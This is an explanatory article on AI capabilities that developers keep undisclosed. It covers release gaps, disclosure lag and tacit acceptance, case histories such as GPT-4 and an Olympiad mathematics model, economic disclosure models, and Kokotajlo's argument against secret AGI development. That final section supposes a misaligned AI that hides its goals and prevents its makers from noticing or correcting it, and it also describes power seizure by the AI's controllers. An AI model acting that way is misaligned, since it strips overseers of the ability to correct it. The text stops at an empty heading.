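# Public and government reaction to undisclosed frontier AI capabilities

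## What an undisclosed AI capability is, and what it means to accept one

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a finished system normally spends months inside the company before customers can use it. During those months, staff test and adjust the system and often use it for their own projects. A few business partners may try it, and a government agency may examine it. Everyone else learns about the system when the company announces it or when information about it leaks.

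At almost any moment, then, some people know that a machine can do something most of the world assumes no machine can do yet. Some of them could object, pass a law or call a newspaper, but many do nothing. To work out whether this situation can last, and what ends it once the facts are out, we first need to define our terms carefully, because people do nothing for several reasons that look alike to an observer.

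### The terms

OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was already a frontier AI system in the autumn of 2022, months before the public could use it. What it could do in those months was an *undisclosed capability*, meaning something an AI system can do that its developer knows of and has not made public. The developer has to know of it because nobody can disclose or accept an ability that nobody has noticed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, raises the possibility that companies learn what a new system can do mainly from staff who use it day to day, and less from systematic testing. The study acknowledges that this is partly speculation, since outsiders see so little. But developers are sometimes surprised. Even the people who had worked on ChatGPT seem not to have expected the stir it caused, according to Buck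 Shlegeris in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay on Redwood Research's blog.

*Internal deployment* is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, without release to outsiders. For instance, Google's engineers have a coding assistant called "Gemini for Google", which is trained on the company's own data and kept for internal use (Delaney and Acharya, 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier*). Definitions differ on whether outsiders can also have access. Apollo Research counts a system only while the developer alone can use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data for the next model, even if customers can buy the same model.

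The narrower meaning fits the question of secrecy better, but the wider one also covers cases where the public has a model with the same name as a company's internal one but lacks some of its capabilities. Companies often keep for research "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that an internal system may be able to run code on company servers, which a public chatbot cannot do.

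That difference is one form of the *release gap*, the distance in time or ability between a developer's best internal system and its best public one. If a company's internal model wins a mathematics medal that its public models cannot win, the company has a release gap in ability. If customers get an equally good model six months later, the gap in time was six months. The *disclosure lag* is the time between an event, or the developer's discovery of it, and the day a given audience hears of it. The lag for a single event can be zero for the staff, a month for a ministry and a year for voters.

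Lags differ between audiences because of *selective disclosure*, which means telling a chosen audience but not the public. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates some companies' frontier models for national security risks before release, so it learns things about them that the public does not yet know. Anthropic was already testing its Claude Mythos model with select customers when a leak exposed it in March 2026. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that Anthropic then confirmed the model's existence to Fortune magazine. Such a confirmation, by the holder of a capability or by a government, is an *acknowledgement*.

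A widely known fact remains an *open secret* until someone responsible confirms it. Open secrets are common at AI companies. Shlegeris, who works outside these companies, writes that he often gets good gossip about one of them from friends at another.

*Common knowledge* requires more than a fact being widely known. Everyone must also know that the others know it, and so on without end. A developer comes close to producing common knowledge by posting a result in public, where rivals, reporters and officials can all see one another reading it. A rumour doesn't produce it, because people who hear the rumour don't know who else has heard it. OpenAI may have misjudged what its rivals knew. It was secretive at first about its method of training models to reason step by step, and Shlegeris has heard that it wrongly assumed the other companies already knew the method, though this is hearsay.

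### Four situations that are easy to confuse

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, and that it would not release anything so good at mathematics for several months. The public could not use the model and no doubt lacked many details about it, but anyone who disliked the idea of a company holding such a system knew enough to say so.

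Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have heard of this ability a few weeks earlier, so it makes no sense to ask whether the public tolerated the model in June. A three-person team at OpenAI had begun the project only a few months before the competition, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, and one OpenAI researcher, whose posts Simon Willison (2025) copied to his weblog, said that the result surprised even many colleagues. A list of fully hidden capabilities will always be too short, and nobody can tell by how much, because it can include only those that somebody later revealed.

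A capability may also be known to a government but to no one else outside the company. CAISI's tests before release can create this situation, at least for a while. Officials then know about the capability and may have some power to act, while voters don't know it exists. If nothing happens, the officials may have accepted the capability, but saying "society has accepted it" would wrongly include the voters.

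Finally, an incident can reveal a capability through its effects, at a time the developer did not choose. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying the news site Axios, connects unreleased models with the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other incidents show the public that models exist but not how good they are. In July 2025, as Delaney and Acharya recount, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the company xAI.

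### Acceptance, and what only looks like it

*Tacit acceptance* means knowing of a capability, being able to object or act, and doing neither. The term excludes people who do not know of the capability, people who know but have no means of acting, and people who are glad of it, because approval is more than toleration. People in these groups may be just as quiet as those who tacitly accept the capability, so silence alone does not show tacit acceptance.

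Dates are the best evidence of whether people were silent about a capability because they didn't know of it. If a legislator hears of a model on Monday and demands a hearing on Wednesday, her earlier silence was due to ignorance. If a briefing note shows that she had known for a year, her silence had another cause. So when each audience learned of a capability matters more than when the capability was developed. Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that American policymakers were "flying blind" about the systems inside private companies. If they were right, the quiet in Congress up to then is poor evidence that Congress was content. It is still some evidence, because their essay publicly described the general pattern that companies hold better models than they sell, and a person can accept that pattern without knowing any of the particular cases.

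Inability to object is harder to see. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot speak without risk, an agency may have no authority over a system that is not for sale, and an ordinary citizen may have nobody to complain to. The best evidence comes when people gain a way to object. If a new law gave employees a protected way to report concerns, a rush of reports would suggest that they had been quiet because they were unable to object. If they knew of the channel and trusted it but made no reports, acceptance would become a better explanation. Ability is also a matter of degree. A senator can nearly always ask a question in public, and an engineer can nearly always resign, so a researcher has to judge how much a person would have had to give up to object.

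People's reactions when somebody else objects to a capability help distinguish acceptance from approval. People who approve of the capability defend it. They may already have asked for early access or paid for it, and they would complain if the developer shut the project down. People who merely accepted it have less to defend, and some will join the critics as soon as it is easy to do so.

Someone may also have objected in private. An official who protests in a closed meeting and loses the argument looks the same to the newspapers as one who never minded, and only minutes, letters or later testimony can correct that impression.

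So silence alone does not prove acceptance. A claim of tacit acceptance needs evidence that the people concerned knew about the capability and could have acted, plus some reason to think they were neither protesting in private nor quietly in favour. The public raised no objection to GPT-4 in October 2022 because OpenAI had not yet announced it. The mathematics model is a less clear case because anyone could read about it from July 2025, but readers who did not object may have liked the news or seen nothing objectionable in a mathematics medal.

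### How large the release gap has been

GPT-4 is the standard historical example. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, and released it to the public about seven months later, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). In the meantime, OpenAI evaluated the model, attacked it to find weaknesses and improved it, so the released version differed somewhat from the one that existed in August. ChatGPT came out during this period, in November 2022, using a weaker model, and millions of people formed their idea of what AI could do from a system that OpenAI had already surpassed.

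The wait was longer for o1, OpenAI's first model to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. Shlegeris puts it at ten months, because the project existed by November 2023 under the name Q* and o1 went on sale in September 2024.

The mathematics model of July 2025 shows that undisclosed models can be ahead of public ones in ability as well as in time. Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote, in a thread that Willison reproduced, that it solved five of the six Olympiad problems and earned 35 of 42 points. Three former medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. Some caution is needed because this was OpenAI's own evaluation and not an official entry. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports that only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold. The Decoder (2025) noted that models the public could use,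 including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's own o3, did not reach the bronze threshold on the same problems.

Part of the difference was how long the model could work. The OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison said it thought for hours, while o1 had thought for seconds. Running a model for longer costs more money, so a company could produce a gap like this without a secret invention, by spending more computing power on a problem than it could offer to every customer.

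OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 but held back the mathematics model. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, first said a public release was possible by the end of the year. In The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, he was still talking about a release in the coming months. The disclosure lag was shorter than for GPT-4. The public officially learned of GPT-4's abilities on the day of its release, after a seven-month delay, but learned of the Olympiad result in the month of the competition, before the model was available. Treating the release date as the disclosure date would therefore be badly wrong for the mathematics model.

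There is no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so outsiders mostly have to judge the current size of the gap from what companies volunteer. The best estimate is a considered guess that Shlegeris made after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. He asked himself how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a frontier AI company, counting only information that helps make AI go well. His answer was 2.5 months, and the median answer from the company staff he had asked was similar.

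That number covers everything an insider learns, including how companies train models to behave safely, which Shlegeris considers more important than early news of capabilities. It also starts from what he already knows as a well-connected researcher who hears a lot of gossip, so the gap must be larger for a legislator or a newspaper reader. He thought insiders were not far ahead on capabilities alone, because competition was pushing companies to release models soon after testing. Mythos was an exception, but Anthropic still published test results one month after it began using the model internally.

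This figure is sometimes confused with one from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. That comparison covers only systems Epoch can test, so it doesn't measure what companies have not shown.

Delaney and Acharya expected the gap to widen, because an AI system able to do the work of engineers and researchers is worth more to its owner as a private tool than as a product. Selling it would let rivals speed up their work too. They thought some important systems might never be released. Shlegeris expected the gap to shrink in the near term, because a company that withheld its best model would fall behind rivals that were releasing theirs. But he too thought the gap would grow if one company pulled clearly ahead,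 so the disagreement is mainly about how long the race will stay close.

Reports from late 2026 support the wider gap, so the figure of 2.5 months may now be too low. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios their companies' next models surpass anything released in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some may never be released. No published measurement supports these claims, and the employees cite difficulty controlling the models rather than the commercial motive that Delaney and Acharya had in mind.

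Even people who worry about a wide gap see some benefit in it. Delaney and Acharya feared that foreign governments would steal internal models, or that saboteurs or the models' own faults would corrupt the systems that help build their successors. They also saw the months before release as an "adaptation buffer". Security firms could use a new model during that time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers got anything similar, but the buffer only helps people who know it has started.

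### Who learns, and in what order

News of an undisclosed capability usually spreads outward from the developer, but there are exceptions. Some employees learn later than others because companies keep some projects closed to most of their staff. Partners may learn before or after government agencies, depending on whether the developer wants customers or a security review first. After a leak or an incident, the public can learn before nearly everyone else.

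| Audience | When it usually learns | What it usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | First, often months before outsiders | Use of the model and internal test results, within the limits of their project |
| Selected partners | Before the announcement, if the developer wants early testers or customers | Limited access, often under a duty of confidentiality |
| Government agencies | Before release if they test the model, otherwise around the announcement | Test access or a briefing |
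| Legislators | With the public, or shortly before | Company statements, briefings and answers to questions |
| Public | At the announcement or release, or through a leak or incident | The developer's own account, and later perhaps the product |

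## Theory: why secrets are kept, tolerated and brought into the open

A capability stays undisclosed only while its developer prefers not to reveal it and everyone else who knows about it stays quiet. Economists have studied decisions like the developer's for decades, usually by asking what companies choose to tell investors. Philosophers, sociologists, political scientists and lawyers have studied how other people who know a secret behave. Very little of this work concerns AI, and the numbers below are illustrative. Theoretical models can show that secrecy could last or would break down, but not how often either happens.

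### Why silence is hard to keep up

Suppose the capability of a developer's best system is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the value, but investors know only the range. The developer can either prove the value with evidence anyone can check or say nothing, but it cannot lie. It wants investors to think as highly of its system as possible.

If every developer kept quiet, investors would assume the average, 50. A developer at 80 is undervalued at that estimate, so it publishes, and so does everyone else above 50. Investors then know that a silent developer is somewhere between 0 and 50, and they assume 25. Now developers between 25 and 50 do better by publishing. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues as the estimate for silent developers drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain from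 publishing.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described the process with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A buyer who hears that a box has at least six apples should conclude that it has exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. The seller has no competitors, but the buyers' suspicion is enough to keep him from benefiting from a vague claim. By the same reasoning, a developer far ahead of its rivals gains nothing by merely hinting at how good its internal model is.

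Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same result for a salesman facing a buyer of "extreme skepticism", who assumes that the salesman hides only what would hurt the sale. The result requires that communication be free and that the buyer be able to check even the salesman's claim that he has reported everything he knows. AI developers can't offer that kind of check. OpenAI could show that its model solved Olympiad problems by handing over the proofs, but no company can easily prove that it has no better model on its servers.

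Buyers also have limited time. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the salesman holds many pieces of data and the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Companies probably choose the test scores in a launch announcement in much the same way. A sceptical reader will assume that the missing scores are no better than the published ones, but still won't know what they are.

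Grossman set aside information that takes great effort to explain. His example is a doctor who would have to put a patient through years of medical school to convey his contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could check the claim. Much of what matters about an internal AI system is similarly hard to explain. Outsiders can check a benchmark score, but they might need months inside the company to judge how much the system speeds up its engineers.

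### What publication costs

Publishing can also hurt the developer, usually by helping its rivals. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, added this cost to the model in 1983. Suppose the cost is 20. A developer with capability *t* gets *t* − 20 if it publishes and *t*/2, the average of everyone between 0 and *t*, if it stays silent. The two options are equally good when *t* − 20 = *t*/2, so *t* = 40. Developers above 40 publish, while those below 40 stay silent and investors value them all at 20. A developer at 30 knows that investors underrate it, but publishing would leave it with 10 instead of 20.

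Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* derives the general rule that the cut-off minus the cost equals the average of all values below the cut-off. When capabilities are evenly spread, the cut-off is twice the cost. At a cost of 10, only developers below 20 stay silent, and at a cost of 50 or more, everybody does. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* explains that investors in Verrecchia's original model also disliked uncertainty. Such investors would mark a silent developer down further, so somewhat fewer developers would stay silent than in the simple version.

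How much disclosure harms a company depends on how rivals react. A company has good reason to publish news that discourages them, such as that it has secured cheap supplies. But some good news attracts rivals, such as high demand for a shared product. Smith classes technological progress as discouraging news. In AI, progress could have either effect, because a long lead may discourage rivals while proof that a method works shows them what to pursue. OpenAI's early secrecy about how it trained models to reason makes more sense if it feared giving rivals that proof.

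Smith also describes a model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton in which a company wants to keep a newcomer out of its market. If the market already looks attractive, or entry is cheap, the newcomer will probably enter anyway, so the company may as well publish. Frontier AI developers already face several well-funded competitors, so they have less to lose by publishing a result, though not by publishing the method behind it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* offers a theory of why managers who hold both harmful and harmless information release part of it, as a developer could by publishing a model's score but not its method.

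### When a developer would rather look weak

Investors reward capability, but a government may respond to it with restrictions. Suppose a government regulates developers more heavily the more capable it thinks their systems are, and that capability is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If all developers keep quiet, the government assumes each system is at the average, 50. Developers below 50 then prove that their systems are less capable than that. Those still silent now average 75, so developers between 50 and 75 disclose too, which raises the estimate to 87.5, and so on. In the end only the most capable developer is silent, and the government can infer its capability from that.

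This reversed version works only if weak developers can prove that they are weak, which is hard. A model may fail a test because nobody prompted it well, and a company that shows a weak model may have a stronger one. Without that proof, the government learns little from silence and keeps assuming that a silent developer is about average, which benefits the strongest developers most.

Real developers face investors and governments together. Suppose publishing carries no penalty for capabilities up to 80, but a developer that reveals anything above 80 loses 60 to the resulting restrictions. A developer at 100 would keep only 40 by publishing. Developers below about 43 then stay silent, those between 43 and 80 publish, and those above 80 also stay silent. The silent group is 43 parts developers averaging about 22 and 20 parts developers averaging 90, for an overall average of about 43. Even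 the developer at 100 prefers silence, because it gets that average instead of 40. Nearly a third of the silent developers are above 80, and outsiders cannot tell which ones.

Alfred Wagenhofer found a pattern of this kind in 1990. In his model, as Smith summarises it, very good news provokes someone who can harm the company, and the company discloses only middling values. A developer in this position would like to share very good news privately with investors but not with the government. Wanting to look strong to one audience and weak to another is therefore enough to motivate selective disclosure.

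### When outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose

Companies withhold even harmless information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers withhold information such as an earnings forecast, whose release would move the share price but wouldn't change later earnings. One answer is that investors often can't tell whether the manager has a forecast.

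The counterpart in AI is a developer that hasn't yet tested its new system. Suppose a quarter of developers are in that position and can't prove it, and publishing is again free. Out of 100 developers, 25 have nothing to report, and investors' best guess of their value is 50. The other 75 know their value. If those below 33.3 stay silent, that adds 25 silent developers with an average value of 16.7. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent developer at the average of 50 and 16.7, which is 33.3. A developer at exactly 33.3 therefore gets the same valuation whether it publishes or stays silent, so 33.3 is the cut-off.

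In Smith's notation *p* is the chance that there is nothing to disclose. For capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 the condition is

*t* = [50*p* + (1 − *p*)(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(*t*/100)].

The cut-off is 41 if half of all developers have nothing to disclose, and 24 if only a tenth do. If every developer has something to disclose, the cut-off falls to zero and they all disclose. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found, in a related model, that the cut-off also falls as investors become more likely to know whether the company has received any information, even if they don't know what the information is.

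When the audience is a government and developers can prove weakness, the result reverses. The cut-off becomes 66.7, and developers above it stay silent, so they can't be told apart from those who haven't tested. The most capable frontier AI developers could likewise say nothing, because officials can't rule out that the tests are still running.

 

In these models, a fixed share of developers have not run the test. In practice, a company that expects an unwelcome result can delay testing, and a rule that rewards companies for not knowing would encourage them to delay.

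Smith suggests using Verrecchia's model, based on the cost of disclosure, when everyone knows that a company has the information, and Dye's model, based on uncertainty about whether it does, when results arrive at times outsiders can't see, as with clinical trials. Training runs look more like clinical trials until a model's name leaks. Neither model fits the corporate evidence perfectly, because managers volunteer bad news more often than the models predict, according to work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Managers may do this because they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit.

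### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Staff, partners and officials who know of a capability may stay silent because objecting alone is dangerous.

The philosopher David Lewis gave common knowledge its first careful treatment in *Convention* (1969), as part of an account of how people coordinate without explicit agreement. Michael Chwe applied the idea to public ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001), arguing that much of a ceremony's purpose is to let people see everyone else hearing the same message.

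Suppose two legislators have each learned of a worrying unreleased model. If both demand a hearing, each gains 4. If only one does, she looks alarmist and loses 6. A legislator who does nothing gets 0. If a legislator thinks the other will demand a hearing with probability *q*, her expected payoff from demanding one is 4*q* − 6(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 0.6.

Now suppose each legislator learned of the model in a private briefing. The first knows that the second was briefed, but the second thinks there is a 50% chance that the first was. The second puts the chance that the first will act at 50% at most, so she doesn't act. The first can work this out, so she doesn't act either, even though both know about the model and she knows that the second knows.

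A front-page report can change this without telling either of them anything new about the model. Each can now be confident that the other knows, and that the other is equally confident that she knows. This makes joint action possible but doesn't guarantee a hearing, because if each still expects the other to do nothing, doing nothing remains the better choice.

The required probability is the loss from acting alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting together. If the lone objector lost 1 instead of 6, a probability of 0.2 would be enough. Protecting people who object alone can therefore have much the same effect as publicity, which is one argument for protecting whistleblowers by law.

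### Thresholds and hidden preferences

With more than two people, small differences between them can decide the outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the standard example in 1978. In a crowd of 100 people, each person will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person at 0 starts, which brings in the person at 1, then the person at 2, until all 100 are rioting.

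If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still starts rioting, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one participant. This change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter would describe a mob in one town and a lone troublemaker in the other, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Objections to an AI capability could work the same way. In the stalled crowd, one extra objector from outside would bring in the two people with a threshold of 2, and everyone else would then follow. So the size of a public reaction is a poor measure of how much people minded beforehand, and a lack of reaction in the week after a disclosure is poor evidence that they didn't mind.

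In Granovetter's model, people can see how many others have joined. The economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people conceal what they want, which he called preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many of the people who took part. Citizens who disliked the regime praised it in public, so each of them overestimated its support. Once some people dared to protest, others discovered how many agreed with them.

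Secrecy makes this worse, because if officials object to a capability only in closed meetings, other potential objectors can't count them. Falsification can also hide approval. Once criticism of AI companies is popular, officials who privately welcome a powerful model may join in, and the later outcry would then make the earlier acceptance look smaller than it was.

### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

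Governments that catch a rival in a secret operation often keep quiet, even though they have an obvious reason to expose it. Fear of standing alone doesn't explain this silence. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* that both sides conceal covert military interventions because they fear a wider war. One of his main cases is the air war over Korea, in which Soviet and American pilots fought each other.

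Publicity would rouse citizens who want a harder response, and leaders on either side might find it difficult to refuse them. By hiding its intervention, a state also signals to its rival that it wants to keep the fight limited, and the rival signals the same by keeping the secret. Carson calls this collusion, but a review in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that he mostly means tacit cooperation rather than an agreement. For example, if a government would gain 3 units by embarrassing its rival and lose 50 in a wider war, it should keep quiet whenever exposure raises the chance of that war by more than 6 percentage points.

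The theory also covers open secrets. The review mentions Russian forces in eastern Ukraine and American aid to Syrian rebels, which governments declined to acknowledge long after the press had exposed them. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* treats such cases as the harder puzzle, since hiding what everyone knows looks pointless. Carson answers that acknowledgement still matters, because a leader who confirms an attack must explain why he isn't responding to it. If he confirms nothing, he can let it pass. The Chicago Maroon's *What is the point of keeping a secret* reports him saying that this matters for every type of regime, because all governments need to communicate with one another.

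An enemy may also stay silent for other reasons. The Hudson Institute's review of *Secret Wars* objects that a government which complains and then does little advertises its weakness. A government may also worry that a dovish public would turn against the whole conflict, the opposite of the hawkish pressure Carson describes. If Washington knew that China had a better AI system than any American one, or Beijing knew the reverse, that government might keep quiet to avoid speeding up a race, because it had no answer, or because its public might demand that everyone stop development. Only the first of these motives is Carson's mechanism, and outsiders would see the same silence in all three cases.

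### Leaks that governments tolerate

Governments are often lenient with people who reveal their secrets. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) counted roughly a dozen American prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under the administration then in office. Officials kept leaking even though every modern president had condemned it.

The US government rarely punishes leakers. The usual explanation is that they are hard to identify and that a trial could expose more secrets. Pozen, a law professor, thinks this is incomplete because senior officials benefit from leaks. They like to plant stories anonymously, and readers take a planted story more seriously if it might be a real leak. If the government punished every real leak, readers would recognise the rest as official messages. Leaks also placate Congress and the press, and they help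 information move between agencies that classify too much. Many disclosures are neither fully authorised nor fully unauthorised, and Pozen calls these "pleaks".

This fills a gap in the disclosure models. In Grossman's model, buyers ignore a claim that nobody can verify. But they might believe the same claim if it seemed to leak from an employee with no reason to make it. An AI company could therefore profit from loose talk about a remarkable internal model while its spokesman declines to comment, leaving no official claim to check.

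Sagar (2013), a political scientist who has written a book on state secrecy, replied that Pozen underestimates how much law, technology and the strong feelings of the American public prevent the executive from stopping leaks. The eight recent prosecutions don't settle the disagreement. The rise in prosecutions supports Sagar if better electronic records made leakers easier to find, but eight cases are still very few compared with the amount of leaking Pozen describes. A better test is whether enforcement spares leaks that help senior people.

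### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen's earlier paper, *Deep Secrecy* (2010), focuses on what outsiders know about a secret's existence. It builds on a distinction by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. When a boss holds a closed meeting about an employee, the secret is shallow if she knows about the meeting but not what anyone said, and deep if she has no idea that there was a meeting. Unless she knows about it, she can't respond by asking what was said, complaining or looking for another job.

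For government secrets, Pozen replaces the two categories with a scale that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. As more people hear that something is planned, leaks become more likely, and outsiders can piece together what they've heard. But the plot is also at risk if just a few Justice Department lawyers learn of it, because their job is to enforce the laws against assassination. Likewise, an AI company's secret may be at more risk if two government safety testers learn it than if a hundred more of the company's engineers do.

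How deep a secret seems also depends on how generally it is described. It is no secret that AI companies have better models internally, but a particular model with an unexpected ability can still be a deep secret. OpenAI's mathematics model was probably a deep secret until the company announced it, and a shallow one afterwards.

Tacit acceptance is possible only for shallow secrets, which Pozen regards as much easier to justify than deep ones. His remedy is to disclose that secrets exist without revealing their contents. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) explains that people who use freedom-of-information law can't request a document they have never heard of. In Dye's model, the same remedy would reduce *p*, the probability that a developer has no results to disclose, to zero. A rule that made developers announce when they had trained and tested a new system might therefore lead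 them to publish the results too, at least where publication does the developer little harm.

Shallow secrets can still do harm. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, points to ones that conceal illegal government conduct. Citizens may know that a programme exists but be unable to tell that it breaks the law. Dreyfuss (2024), in *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets*, raises a similar concern about companies. Trade secrets normally come out when a competitor invents the same thing or takes the product apart, but some never do, and her examples include the algorithms and training data behind automated decisions. A model that a company uses only internally is especially likely to stay secret, because competitors have no product to take apart. Dreyfuss wants ways to require disclosure of such secrets while still respecting the purposes of trade secrecy law.

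### Where the models disagree

When a hidden system comes to light, researchers can compare it with what other companies had published at the time. If every company loses equally by publishing, hidden systems should be weaker than published ones, but if developers fear regulation, some should be much stronger. Journalists and investigators look harder for impressive secrets than for dull ones, though, so the known cases will tend to be strong systems whichever explanation is right.

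Dye's and Verrecchia's models predict different responses to a leak that reveals an AI system's name but not its abilities. In Dye's model, the developer was relying on doubt about whether it had anything to disclose. The leak removes that doubt, so the developer should publish soon afterwards. In Verrecchia's model, it should wait until disclosure would do it less harm, for instance because a rival has caught up.

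Officials who had a private briefing offer a way to test whether common knowledge affects when people act. If they act only after a news report that tells them nothing new, they may have been waiting until they knew that others knew. Or they may have been waiting for voters to get angry. An official who acts within hours of the report, before any polls or letters, is better evidence for coordination.

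If Chwe is right that publicity is what matters, most of the reaction should follow a prominent leak, and official confirmation should add little. Carson argues that governments can tolerate an exposed secret for years and that confirmation is the dangerous step. The most useful cases for comparing these accounts are those with a long gap between leak and confirmation, and Israel's nuclear weapons are the best-known example.

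Pozen would expect a secret to become harder to keep as more kinds of people learn it. Carson's cases suggest that even hostile governments can safely share a secret if they all fear the same consequence. The two views are compatible if a secret's survival depends on whether the people who learn it have a reason to reveal it, but one has to identify that reason before the secret gets out.

That problem is most serious for threshold models. Almost any outcome fits some set of thresholds, so a researcher who infers the thresholds from the outcome has not explained that outcome. Testing the models requires separate evidence of what people thought beforehand, such as anonymous surveys or experiments on how people judge secrecy.

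### What the models leave out

These models don't form a single theory. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, surveyed the accounting literature and found no unifying theory even there, only many stylised models that each address a small part of the problem. The disclosure models treat a company as one person with one aim, although its researchers may want to publish while its lawyers don't. They also reduce capability to a single number, although an AI system can be excellent at mathematics and poor at much else.

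The models of why people keep quiet assume that those people already want something, such as a hearing or a limited war. But many people who hear of a new AI capability may not understand it or care about it, which could explain their silence without a theory of coordination. Nor is their silence acceptance in any strong sense, since they have never weighed the matter.

Nearly all the models also assume that somebody decides when the secret comes out, which isn't true when an incident like the Hugging Face attack reveals it.

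## Arguments and scenarios about developing advanced AI in secret

Unlike an unpublished earnings forecast, an undisclosed AI system can do work while a company keeps it secret, such as writing software, advising executives and helping to build its successor. Theories of disclosure don't account for this difference. Writers who address it have had few real cases to study, so they have relied on arguments and invented scenarios about the next few years.

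### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secret development in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train one before the decade ends.

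He argues that, by default, outsiders won't hear of it for some months. He guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they would fear that the public would turn against them, rivals would race harder and the government would slow them down. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

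A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was *aligned*, meaning that it really had the goals its developers intended. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the company to include the White House in that group, because a president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. If the company has already told him and asked for help keeping the system from China, he will see the whistleblower as a traitor.

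A small group developing advanced AI in secret may wrongly conclude that its system is aligned. If the system is more capable than its makers, it could then stop them from noticing or correcting the mistake. Even if the system is aligned, the people who control it would have unprecedented power over everyone else. They could use that power to take over the government, or merely to avoid standing trial for reckless decisions they made while developing the system.

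Kokotajlo thinks misalignment is the most likely outcome, but his rough odds for the different kinds are hard to use. They add up to 95%, and the largest, 35%, is for a category his list doesn't define.

### How well the premises hold up

The guess of three to nine months fits GPT-4 but not the Olympiad model or Mythos, whose abilities OpenAI and Anthropic announced sooner. These cases don't refute Kokotajlo's prediction, though, because it concerns a system that its owner has much stronger reasons to hide.

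His claim about oversight depends on outsiders finding faults that insiders miss. He wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to internal models, and he expects 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to go into checking them. But he says nobody can yet measure what goals a trained system has. If the system hides its goals well, outsiders may see the same good behaviour that the staff saw. Outsiders would be more useful for finding ordinary faults and for criticising the company's reasoning, since they have less reason to want a reassuring answer.

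Kokotajlo's own historical example can support either side of the argument about secrecy. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and a small group working in secret correctly concluded that it would not. But they could calculate the answer from known physics, and AI developers have no comparable laws that predict what goals a system will learn.

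The argument about power depends on one group being far ahead, but not on misalignment. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has itself questioned that assumption. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and imagines a race in which two rivals trail the leader by only a month. Three companies in that position would limit one another, and a secret would be three times as exposed to disgruntled staff. A one-month lead could still matter a great deal if AI had already sped up research tenfold, because it would equal ten months of progress at the old pace.

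### The case for secrecy

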